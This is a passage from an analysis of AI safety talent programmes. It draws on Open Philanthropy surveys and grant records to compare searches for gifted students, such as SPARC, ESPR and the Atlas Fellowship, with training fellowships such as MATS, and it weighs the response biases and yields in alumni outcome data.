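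80,000 Hours, student and local groups, the Centre for Effective Altruism (which runs the movement's main conferences) and the Future of Humanity Institute did well on several measures, as did the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. Personal contact also mattered a great deal. On the open question, it received about 30% of the credit that the team could assign, compared with 40% for organisations, 15% for writing and 10% for groups and forums. Some individuals scored as highly as organisations by giving advice and making introductions, much as Nielsen did for Olah. Funders will find this hard to act on, because they can pay for a retreat but cannot arrange for the right two people to meet there.

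The weights also allow a more direct test of the case for talent searches. If exceptional people enter by unusual routes, some influences should rank high among the highly weighted respondents and low in the plain count. OpenAI did, because its employees had high weights and credited their employer. But influences that had helped many respondents had generally also helped a large share of the most highly rated ones. A funder can therefore believe that a few people matter far more than the rest and still expect to find them through the same groups and websites as everyone else. The test is weak because all 217 people had already met a high standard, and an adviser's guess in 2020 is a poor substitute for knowing who became influential.

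The answers about age are more favorable to early searches. Respondents first heard the ideas at 20, on average, and thought 16 would have been the best age to hear them. Only five wished they had heard them later. Many said they would have liked to hear them before university, when they could still have changed what they studied. But people who hold a set of beliefs often wish they had come across them sooner, and the sample would not include anyone the ideas had put off at 16.

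### Four universities

In the open question, respondents named student and local groups more often than anything else on the list. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, looked at which groups respondents credited. Of the 217 respondents, 155 had some contact with a group, and together they mentioned 66 different ones. Subtracting Rose's totals from one another gives the following split of the groups' impact points.

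| Where the group was | Share of points | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |
| Other universities in the world's top 15 | 12% | 8% |
| All other universities | 8% | 15% |
| Outside universities, such as city groups | 36% | 24% |

About half the credit therefore went to groups at four universities. This matters for the choice between searching and training, because a student group at Oxford or Stanford is closer to the second stage of a talent search than to an open course. Anyone on campus can join a reading group without a medal or a publication, but everyone there has already got through a demanding admissions process, which no AI safety funder had to pay for.

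The respondents' education supports this reading. Of these people, whom Open Philanthropy's advisers had rated highly, some 61% had studied at a top-15 university and 44% had taken their first degree at one. In an open 2019 survey of the effective altruism movement, about 15% had taken their first degree at such a university.

Admissions may even explain more than the groups do. About 7% of respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, against 8% each at Oxford and Cambridge, but MIT had only about 4,500 undergraduates and the other two had about 12,000 each. Per student, MIT produced roughly twice as many respondents, although its group was not one of the four that received most of the credit. Rose suggests that groups at places such as MIT and Princeton might be able to do much more. Alternatively, many MIT students may enter this work without a strong group of their own, perhaps because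 they are technical or because Harvard's groups are nearby.

The four groups also had advantages unrelated to their students. They were older than some groups at other leading universities, which began in 2016 or later, too late to have much effect on a survey about 2015 to 2018. Oxford was home to the Future of Humanity Institute, which drew some people who were already interested. Open Philanthropy's advisers could recommend only people they knew of, and they were more likely to know of a student in Oxford or the Bay Area than one in Warsaw.

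Rose adds that a fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Some said the group had influenced them because running it drew them further into the ideas. That may well be true, but a student willing to start a group from nothing was already unusually motivated, so the group may have sped up their involvement without having recruited them.

Groups at universities other than the famous four earned only 8% of the points in the plain count, but 15% once the team applied the weights. The respondents they had helped were therefore rated more highly, on average, than those helped by groups at the famous four. Berkeley, which just missed the top 15, accounts for about 4 of the 15 percentage points. So few people were involved that two or three very high weights could explain the rest, and it would be rash to conclude that less famous universities have better researchers.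 Still, the result suggests that a funder who paid only for groups at the four would have missed some of the people it valued most.

Neither of Open Philanthropy's surveys separates the effect of a university group from that of the university itself. That would require comparing similar universities with and without a group, or counting how many students entered the field before and after a group opened.

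### The 2023 survey

The second survey had 329 respondents. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reported the results in March 2026, together with the testimonies of Nanda, Hobbhahn and others. As in the first survey, respondents named the four influences that had mattered most to their careers without first seeing a list. The most common answers are below, followed by the programmes most relevant to the choice between searches and pipelines.

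| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| ESPR | 7 | 2% |
| Redwood's machine-learning bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS (then called SERI MATS) | 6 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

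SPARC and AI Safety Camp are not in the published list, whose smallest entries have five mentions. Each presumably had four or fewer, though the free-text answers were sorted by hand into categories that Bergal calls somewhat subjective.

The 25% for university groups in 2023 can't be compared directly with the 2020 percentages, so it isn't evidence of growth. The 2020 percentages were shares of impact points, and no influence had more than 10%. The 2023 figure is the share of people who named university groups, and each person could name up to four influences. If all 329 people named four, they made 1,316 choices, and the 82 for university groups were about 6% of the total.

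The figures in the table are a rough guide to coverage. University groups played a part in a quarter of these careers, while the two programmes for teenagers, ESPR and Atlas, had at most 13 people between them, or 4%. MATS was still so new that its six mentions are a poor measure of its present importance. The online course's five mentions may also understate its reach. Kaufman's reading group at Harvard used the AI Safety Fundamentals course, and its students would probably have credited the university group instead.

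The answers mainly reflect effects from 2020 to 2022, according to Bergal, and some of the influences no longer exist. The FTX Foundation, which had as many mentions as ESPR, collapsed with its parent company in November 2022. The Future of Humanity Institute, which had nine mentions, has also closed.

### Mentions per participant

A camp that takes 30 teenagers a year cannot reach as many people as student groups on dozens of campuses. A fairer comparison divides the number of survey respondents who named each program by the number of people who took part in it. The result is a rough measure of yield, although being named in a survey is a much lower standard than producing an influential researcher.

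Suppose first that ESPR had 240 alumni at the time of the survey. Its seven mentions would then come to 2.9 per 100 alumni. University groups, with 82 mentions, would match that rate only if they had about 2,800 members in total.

The assumption of 240 alumni is probably a little high. ESPR's *FAQ* calls the 2026 camp the ninth, which means six had run by the end of 2023 if there was one a year from 2024 to 2026. Open Philanthropy expected about 40 students a year when it made its first grant, and six camps of 40 would give 240. But ESPR now puts the usual number at around 30, which would give 180, and *ESPR-Evaluation Writeup*, by a former student, put it at 20 to 30. The total could be higher than these smaller camp sizes imply, because the camp ran twice in at least one year, according to *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo, apply by June 12th*.

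A second estimate starts from the total number of alumni, which ESPR puts at almost 400 across all its parent organisation's camps. FABRIC's list of events shows seven camps in 2024 and 2025. At 30 students each, those account for 210 people and leave about 190 from earlier years. If the figure of 400 predates the 2025 camps, the remainder rises to about 280. A range of 120 to 280 covers all these possibilities, and something near 200 seems most likely.

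The number of people in university groups is much harder to estimate, because it depends on who counts as a member. Respondents named 66 groups in 2020, which allows a rough estimate. Counting only regulars, at perhaps ten per group, gives about 660 people, but the total was probably well above 2,800 if everyone who ever joined a reading group counts. A total of 2,800 would be an average of about 43 per group, and a group that ran two reading groups of eight people every year would pass that in its third year.

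The next table shows ESPR's rate of mentions divided by the rate for university groups. A figure above 1 favours the camp.

| ESPR alumni | 1,000 group members | 3,000 group members | 10,000 group members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| 180 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| 240 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 280 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

The result depends much more on the size of the groups than on the number of ESPR alumni. The camp looks several times as productive per person as the groups if membership is defined broadly, but less productive if it is defined strictly. Neither definition is wrong, but everyone at ESPR spent ten days or two weeks there, so it would be unfair for a funder to compare them with students who came to one meeting.

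Chance also has a large effect on a count of seven. If Open Philanthropy surveyed another similar group and the camp's true rate stayed the same, the count could easily be anywhere from 3 to 14, or about 1 to 6 mentions per 100 alumni, given 240 alumni. Chance could therefore easily explain the difference between ESPR's count of seven and MATS's count of six.

Age also complicates the comparison. A student who went to ESPR at 17 in 2022 was unlikely to be surveyed a year later among people with careers. Counting only the four camps from 2016 to 2019, with 20 to 40 students each, would raise the rate to between 4 and 9 per 100. But Open Philanthropy invited some promising people at an early stage, and the same correction would remove many first-year students from the university groups.

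Among the adult programmes, MATS would have matched ESPR's rate of 2.9 mentions per 100 alumni with about 206 alumni. Its first full round had 31 fellows, so by 2023 it probably had fewer than 206 alumni and a higher rate than ESPR. The online course that became BlueDot's taught about 400 people in 2022. Its five mentions give a rate of 1.3 per 100, or less if earlier participants are counted. A lower rate than ESPR's is unsurprising, because the course required much less of its applicants and spent much less.

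Selection effects could explain both gaps. MATS's applicants had already decided to try AI safety research, while an ESPR student might go on to biology, a start-up or a trading firm. ESPR's organisers chose students for mathematical talent, which the online course did not require.

### Who asked, and who was missing

Open Philanthropy ran both surveys partly to judge its own grants. In 2023, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding among their top four influences. 80,000 Hours, which was one of the grantees and the second most common answer, cites this result as evidence that deliberate recruitment works. It describes the respondents as people in the field, although some were only promising candidates to join it.

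The 60% may be too high because of how the respondents were found. Bergal says her team gathered them in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations it funds. People recommended by MATS or a university group are likely to have been through one of them. Suppose 100 of the 329 respondents came by that route and all named a funded programme. Then 97 of the other 229, or 42%, also named one. That would still be a large share, but the number who came by that route is unknown. Bergal says her team tries to correct for the problem when it uses the data.

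Respondents also knew who was asking, and in 2020 their forms were not anonymous to Open Philanthropy. The open question came in a survey plainly about effective altruism. People who hope for a grant have some reason to praise a grantee, and ESPR was a substantial one by the time of the second survey. Open Philanthropy had given it $4,715,000 in May 2022, according to the grant's public record. Some of that money paid for a residency in London for former students, which would keep alumni in touch with the field and could also keep the camp fresh in their minds when they answered questions about what had influenced them.

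80,000 Hours, one of the popular answers in Open Philanthropy's survey, also ranked high outside the funder's circle. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* was open to anyone in the effective altruism movement and had about ten times as many respondents. Among those who joined the movement in 2020, 16.5% had first heard of it from 80,000 Hours, just behind the 17.1% who had heard of it from someone they knew. Hearing of the movement is very different from doing research, but this result makes it less likely that 80,000 Hours scored well in Open Philanthropy's survey only because the respondents were close to the funder.

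Even an honest respondent with nothing to gain could be mistaken about what influenced them. *ESPR-Evaluation Writeup*, by a former student who returned to the camp as a junior counsellor, calls participants' estimates of what would have happened without the camp a "swamp of complexity and complications". It cites teaching material from a poverty research centre at MIT, in which weaker methods made a programme's effect look four or five times as large as a randomised trial did, or about as large in the opposite direction. It also notes that one can find glowing testimonials for almost anything.

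ESPR's small size would limit what a trial could detect. According to the write-up, four years of camps, with 60 rejected applicants for comparison, could not reliably detect an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations, though three years might reveal an effect large enough to justify the camp's cost. Effects on careers would be even harder to test. At 2.9 mentions per 100 alumni, a camp of 30 produces about one person who would later name it in a survey like Bergal's, and a difference of one person per year could easily be due to chance.

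People who left the field, or never entered it, are missing from the data. Rose describes the 2020 data as mainly success stories. For all but a few influences, fewer than 10% of the impact points were negative, but someone whom a group had driven away would not have been invited to take the survey. Among the milder negative reactions that the survey did record, organisations and writings associated with the rationality community tended to draw more than the others, even where their overall effect looked strong. This is relevant to ESPR, a camp that grew out of the same community, although the published results include no figure for it.

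Both samples also mixed researchers with people in other jobs. The 2023 sample included staff at AI companies and at technical, policy and training organisations. University groups help people into all these jobs, whereas MATS and Redwood's bootcamps mainly teach technical research. The mixture therefore probably understates how much the specialised programmes matter to researchers. If half the respondents were researchers, including all six who named MATS, its share among researchers would be 3.6%, double its share of the whole sample. The university groups' share would stay at 25% if their mentions were evenly spread. The published table for 2023 also gives every respondent the same weight, whether they founded an organisation because of MATS or work as an operations assistant and enjoyed a reading group.

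## What is known about searches for gifted students

Open Philanthropy gave SPARC four grants totaling $1,744,000 between 2016 and 2024. Its grant pages describe the students SPARC admitted and, in 2016, the camp's finances in some detail, but not what any former student went on to do. Public records are only slightly more informative about ESPR and the Atlas Fellowship, a much more expensive search that opened in 2022 and closed the next year.

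### What SPARC was for

SPARC's early students were often high scorers in mathematics contests, but the intake now seems a little broader. The organisers' recent appeal for donations, Manifund's *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 (SPARC)*, mentions students' strengths in physics and biology as well as mathematics. Three of the roughly 30 students in the latest group had been to the International Mathematical Olympiad.

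The clearest statement that the camp should produce safety-minded AI researchers comes from a 2015 grant. Steinhardt led the application, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, awarded $88,050 over three years. In the institute's *Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition*, the applicants argued that AI's effect on society depends partly on who the researchers are, so the next generation should include more thoughtful and safety-conscious people. They planned to teach AI, how to avoid cognitive biases, and how to choose a career that does a lot of good, with AI safety research as a leading option. Only two classes would specifically cover AI's effects on society.

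Chen, a former student, remembered the teaching as much more general. *Things SPARC* lists twelve things he learned as a student in 2013 and 2014 and a counsellor in 2015. They include applying probability to everyday decisions, treating college tuition as a game theory problem, guarding his time and writing more, but none is about AI. He credited the camp with about a quarter of the life skills he used regularly, and thought people underrated the value of a peer group that liked to discuss how to think. In 2018 he added that his views had changed and that SPARC had "changed direction substantially" since 2015, so his list may be a poor guide to the later camp.

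### Four grants and an exit

| Awarded | Amount | What Open Philanthropy hoped for |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | $304,000 over two years | Wider horizons for very able students; more awareness of effective altruism and AI risk; less time on logistics for the staff |
| 2018 | $560,000 over two years | Wider horizons; more awareness of effective altruism and the issues its supporters care about |
| August 2022 | $700,000 over two years | Students pursuing projects and ideas related to effective altruism and global catastrophic risks |
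| August 2024 | $180,000 | Running costs, as an "exit grant" |

The 2016 grant was mainly for practical needs. SPARC had no full-time staff or reserves, and the money would let it hire a logistics manager jointly with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills and handled SPARC's finances. Open Philanthropy could not yet judge such a young camp by its results, so it relied on the students' evident talent, the opinions of people who knew the camp, and its own high opinion of several instructors.

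Open Philanthropy also listed five questions to ask later: who the new manager was, whether CFAR managed that person well, what SPARC had achieved as a result, how much time the founders had saved, and how corporate fundraising had gone. None was about what the students did next. That was reasonable for a grant meant to relieve overworked volunteers, but it meant the next decision could easily be based on the same impressions as the first.

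In 2018 Open Philanthropy nearly doubled its support and referred readers to the 2016 page for its reasons. By then the earliest students were in their early twenties, so a funder could have asked what they had studied and where they had worked. Open Philanthropy may have asked privately, but it published no answers with the renewal. Its published hopes also became less specific. It named AI risk in 2016 but not in 2018, and in 2022 it wrote of reducing global catastrophic risks.

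Neither Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* (2024) nor the matching entry, Good Ventures' *SPARC — General Support* (2024), gives a reason for the end of Open Philanthropy's support. Two months earlier, Good Ventures, the foundation behind many of Open Philanthropy's grants, had announced that it was leaving a handful of small areas of work. It said that it had spread itself too thin and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. But it didn't name the areas, and neither record mentions the announcement. The exit is therefore not evidence that SPARC had failed, or that it had succeeded and no longer needed the money.

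SPARC continued without Open Philanthropy. Its organisers now put the cost at $100,000 to $150,000 a year, or about $3,300 to $5,000 per student. They report $120,000 from quantitative trading firms and would like other donors so that they don't depend on those firms alone. The firms have their own reasons to support a camp for gifted young mathematicians, since they hire such people. A student joining a trading firm may be a good result for the sponsor, but it isn't what Steinhardt and his colleagues intended in 2015.

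### Staff and students

Christiano, Steinhardt and Critch do not count as researchers SPARC produced, because they were on its staff. In 2016 Christiano was its programme manager while finishing a PhD, Steinhardt was a graduate student who raised money from companies, and Critch, already a research fellow at MIRI, advised on the curriculum. Their later careers do show that the people running the camp were good at recognising an important subject, or at least had chosen one early.

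A few people have been both students and staff. Chen returned as a counsellor, and ESPR's staff page lists Stag Lynn, who was a student at its 2016 camp and then worked there from 2017 to 2021. They count as alumni because they were students first. The page also lists Tomáš Gavenčiak, a researcher in Prague whose interest in how machines might learn values is close to alignment. But he is listed as an instructor, so his work isn't evidence of the camp's effect on its students.

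The staff may still have been an important part of the program for students. Thirty teenagers spent two weeks living alongside people who had thought hard about AI risk when very few others had. A conversation with Shlegeris at a retreat helped steer Kaufman to his job at Redwood, and a conversation with Christiano could have influenced someone at SPARC in a similar way. Chen, however, gave special weight to his fellow students and didn't name any instructor, although he was only one student and was writing about life skills rather than careers.

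If SPARC worked because students met unusual staff, its early results would be a poor guide to the camp a funder could support today. One of Open Philanthropy's goals in 2016 was to make SPARC less dependent on its main volunteers. That makes sense for an organisation, but it might have removed the most valuable part of the camp. Zhang, one of the founders, now directs it. His staff include people from MATS, the interpretability company Goodfire and a trading firm, and instructors with experience at MATS or BlueDot teach the classes on AI safety. These instructors probably know much more about AI safety than a graduate student did in 2013. But meeting them may make less difference to a student who can already find an online course, a university group and hundreds of other people working on the problem.

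Comparing the careers of early and later students would help only a little, because the curriculum and the outside world changed along with the staff. It would be better to ask former students whom they stayed in touch with and who gave them their first introduction in the field.

### ESPR

In 2016 Open Philanthropy set aside $120,000 of a larger grant to CFAR for ESPR's pilot camp, EuroSPARC. The plan was for about 20 students and 10 instructors to meet for eight days, at $6,000 per student, roughly twice SPARC's cost the year before. Unlike SPARC, the pilot paid its instructors. Open Philanthropy intended to ask whether the students were good, whether they enjoyed the camp and whether SPARC's instructors thought it had gone well. Its question for CFAR as a whole was more demanding: how many alumni had changed their career plans because of CFAR's programmes.

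The camp then grew quickly. It received $340,000 in May 2017, according to Good Ventures' *CFAR — European Summer Program on Rationality* (2017), and Open Philanthropy expected it to direct students' attention to problems the foundation considered important. After the camp separated from CFAR, Open Philanthropy gave it another $510,000 over two years. With the pilot and the $4,715,000 from 2022, the total is $5,685,000, more than three times what SPARC received. Open Philanthropy intended the last and largest grant for several summer programmes and an alumni residency, so dividing it by the number of students at one camp would overstate the cost per student.

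ESPR is now one of several camps that FABRIC runs in Europe and Asia, and its main funder is Carina Initiatives. ESPR says that its alumni compose music, found start-ups, research AI and prove theorems, but it doesn't say how many do each, and not all AI research is about safety. Nanda, an influential researcher, attended ESPR, but the evidence for this is his own account rather than an alumni record.

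One influential researcher among almost 400 alumni would be a yield of about 0.25%. This is a lower limit, since ESPR's public description may leave out others. Most alumni have also not had time to succeed, because ESPR describes the vast majority of them as university age or younger.

### The Atlas Fellowship

The Atlas Fellowship tried to do the same thing on a larger scale. Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and a third founder announced it in 2022 in *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*. The fellowship would give about 100 students aged 14 to 19, from anywhere in the world, a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer programme. The founders argued that important problems were short of talented people, while many of the most talented were still in high school, working to impress university admissions officers. They said that money and like-minded company would free these students to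 do something more useful.

The Atlas Fellowship's selection criteria went well beyond mathematics. The site that hosts its *November 2023 Update* (2023) lists intellectual ability, initiative, curiosity and a willingness to seek out evidence against one's own opinions. Olympiad medals, high exam scores, original research and serious personal projects all counted as signs of ability. Applicants solved logic puzzles and answered odd questions, such as whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy our food or our music. Those who passed the written stages had one or more video interviews. The whole process took about five hours.

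Open Philanthropy gave Atlas $8.8 million in 13 months, about five times what SPARC received in eight years. It gave $5 million in March 2022 to help talented students pursue "highly impactful careers", and $1.8 million that December, when it described Atlas's work as applied research into large-scale talent search. Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship — General Support (2023)* (2023) records another $2 million in April 2023. EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* records a further $5 million from the FTX Future Fund, before FTX collapsed.

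Most of the extra cost came from the scholarships. Atlas took 111 students in its first summer, and if each received the full $50,000, the scholarships came to $5.55 million. A $50,000 scholarship is at least ten times what SPARC now spends on a student, and about the same as the guess for a place at MATS. A former SPARC student whom Atlas had turned down questioned the expense in a forum post, *Atlas Fellowship*. The post also listed $1,000 for each of 500 finalists, a $1 million fund for students' projects, and university admissions tutors at $200 to $300 an hour. Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000 for its second year.

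Atlas published more about its results than either of the older camps. The announcement of its second year, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, reported that students rated the programme 9 out of 10 immediately afterwards and again several months later, in anonymous surveys that more than 80% answered. The typical student used techniques from the programme about once a week, compared with about once a month before. In its author's opinion, the experience had been fairly transformative for about 30% of the students, or some 33 people.

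These are respectable early results, but they measure satisfaction and habits, and there was no comparison group. The organisers also said they were not trying to change students' career plans. They had a good reason, which was to avoid pushing their own values on teenagers, but it meant their goal differed from their funder's. The organisers would have counted a student who left Atlas more confident and went into biology as a success, even if that student never worked on the risks Open Philanthropy cared about.

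In November 2023 Vollmer announced that Atlas would close. He had wanted to reach hundreds of students a year, and funders were no longer likely to pay for that. The programme had helped exceptional young people take on ambitious projects, but less than he had hoped. He and other staff also thought they could do more good by working on AI safety themselves, because AI was advancing so quickly.

Vollmer's second reason is the closest thing to a negative finding about any of these searches, and he had every incentive to be positive. But it is hard to use because he mentioned a thorough evaluation of the programme without giving any figures from it. A funder can't tell whether Atlas fell slightly short of a very high target or did little for most of its students. Atlas had also run for only two summers. One 2022 student reported helping to draft a proposal for an international agency to verify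 AI agreements, partly because of what Atlas had taught him. That work is relevant and remarkably early, but the evidence for it is a single testimonial that Atlas chose for its website.

### Searches among adults

A search among adults can produce results much sooner. In 2015 CFAR ran a summer fellowship for MIRI, and by the following year Open Philanthropy thought the fellowship had succeeded in recruiting researchers. When Open Philanthropy decided on its 2016 grant to CFAR, it guessed that these hires might be quite valuable. After completing an evaluation of MIRI, it substantially lowered its estimate of their value but remained unsure. So a funder could see within a year that the fellowship had put people into safety research, but still had to judge whether the research was good.

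Searches among adults can also draw on what people have already done. Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort* describes a two-year programme for people early in their careers who want to work on long-term threats, with $1,889,027 for that year's group. Lin, one of the fellows, had already co-founded Atlas, so her selectors did not have to predict from a school record whether she would start something. She was working on talent searches in India and China, and Atlas paid for her fellowship.

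### From sixteen to thirty

Summer camp students who become research leaders usually do so many years later. Nanda, who skipped the PhD, was leading a team at 26, eight or nine years after ESPR. A student who attends at 17, graduates at 22, finishes a doctorate at 27 and needs three more years to establish a team or an agenda will reach that point at 30, 13 years after the camp. The table applies these two timetables to several groups of students, assuming that all attended at 17.

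| Camp | Students' age in 2026 | Leading by 26 | Leading by 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC 2012 | 31 | 2021 | 2025 |
| SPARC 2013 | 30 | 2022 | 2026 |
| EuroSPARC 2016 | 27 | 2025 | 2029 |
| ESPR 2017 | 26 | 2026 | 2030 |
| Atlas 2022 | 21 | 2031 | 2035 |
| SPARC 2026 | 17 | 2035 | 2039 |

On the slower timetable, only SPARC's first two groups can be judged. On the faster one, everyone who attended SPARC or ESPR up to 2017 has had enough time, though a count now would miss many who are still finishing a doctorate. Atlas cannot be fairly judged as a source of research leaders before the 2030s. SPARC's first students were only about 29 when Open Philanthropy made its last grant to the program.

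Even a complete list of the first two groups would be limited evidence, because at 30 to 35 students a summer they had only about 65 places between them. If 5% of SPARC students became influential researchers, the chance of finding none among 65 would be 0.95⁶⁵, or about 4%. If 1% did, the chance would be 0.99⁶⁵, or about 52%. A funder who found none could therefore rule out a very high yield but not a modest one. Three or four successes would be a striking result for two small camps, although contest winners might have done as well without the camps.

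The long delay also matters to anyone who expects AI to become dangerous soon. A donor who thinks the critical years will be over by 2032 has little use for a researcher who will start leading a team in 2035. The same student could contribute sooner as a junior researcher or an engineer, but then the donor should judge the search by how many useful colleagues it supplies rather than leaders. This would be much quicker to check. MATS and similar fellowships could ask applicants whether they had been to SPARC, ESPR or Atlas, and within a few years the answers would show how many of the students were trying to enter the field and how they compared with other applicants.

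## What training programmes report about their alumni

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, and 46% replied. Of those, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or AI control (ways of using AI systems safely even if they are badly aligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only 1.4% were working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). 68% of respondents had published research. If the 1.4% was a single person, about 70 of roughly 155 alumni replied.

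The first two groups, who are still in the field, add up to 78%. But more than half the alumni did not reply, and people who have left a field have little reason to fill in surveys about it.

### The alumni who did not reply

Calculating a range for all alumni requires no assumptions about non-respondents. The respondents still in the field make up 0.46 × 0.78, or 36%, of all alumni. The total share still in the field is therefore between 36%, if every non-respondent had left, and 36% + 54% = 90%, if every non-respondent had stayed. The same calculation works for the other answers.

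| Outcome | Among those who replied | Lowest possible for all alumni | Highest possible for all alumni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment job or independent research | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| Alignment job | 49% | 23% | 77% |
| Published research | 68% | 31% | 85% |
| Capabilities job | 1.4% | 0.6% | 55% |

The ends of these ranges are very unlikely. If half the non-respondents had stayed, the total would be 63%.

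The capabilities figure is the least reliable, because it probably depends on one answer, and alumni who took jobs that MATS's staff might disapprove of had a reason to ignore the survey. The survey found 35 alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job (49 ÷ 1.4), but a MATS staff member later said that career records showed a ratio of eight to one. A researcher who looked up more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, estimated that about 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. These last two figures cover different people and dates, but both suggest that the survey missed some of the alumni who went into capabilities.

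### Which alumni MATS counts

In a more recent call for applicants, for its ninth round, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, more than 200 of them at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also reported that 10% of the same group had co-founded active start-ups in the field. It did not say how many people graduated before 2025 or how it traced them.

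MATS had trained about 450 people by then. Subtracting the 98 in the most recent round and perhaps 75 others who also finished in 2025 leaves around 280 earlier graduates, which is a rough estimate of the missing denominator. On that guess, about 220 of them were working in the field and about 28 had co-founded a start-up.

In its call for summer 2026, MATS gave nearly the same percentages for "alumni" in general, out of 446 fellows. A later notice again counted only people who graduated before 2025, although the total had passed 500. Ten percent of the 280 earlier graduates is 28 founders, whereas 10% of the 527 alumni MATS counted in 2026 would be 53. The lower figure is safer because two of the three notices limit the claim to earlier graduates.

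The 80% figure reasonably leaves out people who finished only a few months ago, but this means it doesn't cover the most recent and largest rounds, whose fellows are competing with many more people for jobs. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, which both run training programmes, that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026.

### A second survey and a check on it

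MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It gave no response rate, but 123 out of about 450 would be 27%. MATS warned that the respondents were probably more engaged and successful than other alumni, and advised readers to treat the results as an upper limit on the programme's effect.

MATS published detailed results for the 106 respondents whose latest round was the fourth or later. About 68 of them (64%) had published something since MATS, and about 49 (46%) had received funding for further work.

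The figures for employers are unusable. Taken together, they imply that about 95% of respondents worked at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. At least three-quarters would have to belong to both groups. In MATS's summary of the same survey, 50–80% or more worked at safety organisations, so the answers were probably coded incorrectly.

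The publication figures are more useful, because MATS also keeps its own record of what fellows publish, whether or not they answer surveys. That record appears in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of an analysis from May 2026. Comparing the two shows how unusual the respondents were. (Rounds ending in ".1" are extensions, in which some fellows stay on for several more months, and each person appears only under their latest round.)

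| Rounds | Survey respondents who had published | All fellows who had published |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 6.1 | 27 of 33 (82%) | 90 of 126 (71%) |
| 7.0 to 8.1 | 34 of 63 (54%) | 113 of 169 (67%) |

In the older rounds, respondents were 11 percentage points more likely to have published than fellows as a whole. Successful fellows may have been keener to reply, but with 33 respondents the gap could easily be chance. In the newer rounds, respondents were less likely to have published than fellows as a whole, probably because MATS compiled its own record at least seven months after the survey, giving recent fellows more time to publish.

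On this evidence, the survey somewhat overstated MATS's results. A similar gap in 2024 would bring the 78% down to about 67%. This is only a guess, because publishing is different from staying in the field. For example, a fellow who published a paper from their MATS project and then left for an ordinary software job would count as published in both columns.

The same record has an example of a selection effect. Among fellows in rounds 5.0 to 8.1, 75% of those who stayed for an extension had published, compared with 59% of those who did not. The extension gave people more time to finish a paper, but MATS had also chosen them partly for the quality of their research plans. In 2024, MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied to stay on. The 16-point difference therefore reflects both the extra months and the ability of the fellows who got them.

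### Five months after the extension

MATS followed up with those 36 fellows about five months after their extension ended in July 2024, and 18 responded. Eleven (61%) were working full time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three were unemployed. Because the other half didn't respond, the share of all 36 working full time on safety could be anywhere from 31% to 81%.

MATS had selected these 18 people twice, and many had still not found the job they wanted. Almost all had hoped to join an existing safety organisation. MATS found no clear case of a fellow joining a frontier lab as planned, although one joined a lab in a technical job unrelated to safety. Six were doing independent research and four were doing PhDs. One had co-founded a new organisation, Decode Research.

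Independent research may be the most ambiguous category in all these surveys. It can mean pursuing a funded agenda that no employer is working on, or keeping busy between job applications. MATS found that several of the 18 were continuing independent research while they looked for permanent work. The 29% in the 2024 survey who were researching independently probably included both groups, which a funder would value very differently.

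A follow-up after only five months can also understate a programme's results. MATS later claimed more than 200 alumni at established organisations, which suggests that many people found such jobs eventually. A newer follow-up of the same 36 people would be useful.

### What the fellowship added

The percentages above don't show what would have happened without MATS. In its winter 2023–24 round, MATS asked its 63 fellows what they would otherwise have been doing that winter. About 24% said they would have been researching alignment on their own, and 13% with a mentor. Another 21% would have been working at technology companies on something other than alignment, and 13% would have been taking classes.

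Roughly 37% expected to be doing alignment research that winter even without MATS. The 41-point gap between this figure and the 78% who were still in the field in the 2024 survey does not reliably measure MATS's effect. Some of those who expected to be at technology companies would have entered the field a year or two later anyway, so the gap overstates the effect, but some of those who expected to be independent researchers would have given up without a mentor or a salary, which biases it the other way. Respondents had also just won a place on a competitive programme and may have been optimistic about their alternatives.

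In the 2025 survey, alumni most often said that MATS had helped them by improving their research or technical skills, which 32 people named. Thirty named a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 individual support from MATS's staff. MATS concluded that connections and résumés dominated and that fewer people named skills, but that is true only if the résumé, connections and references are added together, which makes 75 mentions.

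The distinction matters for the choice between a talent search and a training pipeline. A fellowship trains people if it improves their skills, but if it gives them a line on a résumé and a reference, it mainly helps employers choose whom to hire, as a talent search does. If the number of jobs is fixed, helping one applicant beat an equally good one adds nothing to the field. But if employers struggle to identify the best applicants, and the best are far more productive than the rest, better information about applicants is very valuable. MATS alumni are well placed to say that a reference got them hired, but they cannot know who would have got the job otherwise.

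### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp's organisers counted 251 participants in 74 teams over its first eight editions. They also keep a list of jobs that alumni have gone on to, which they say includes only the positions they know about. This makes it hard to work out what percentage of alumni stayed in the field, since someone missing from the list may have left or may not have written to the organisers.

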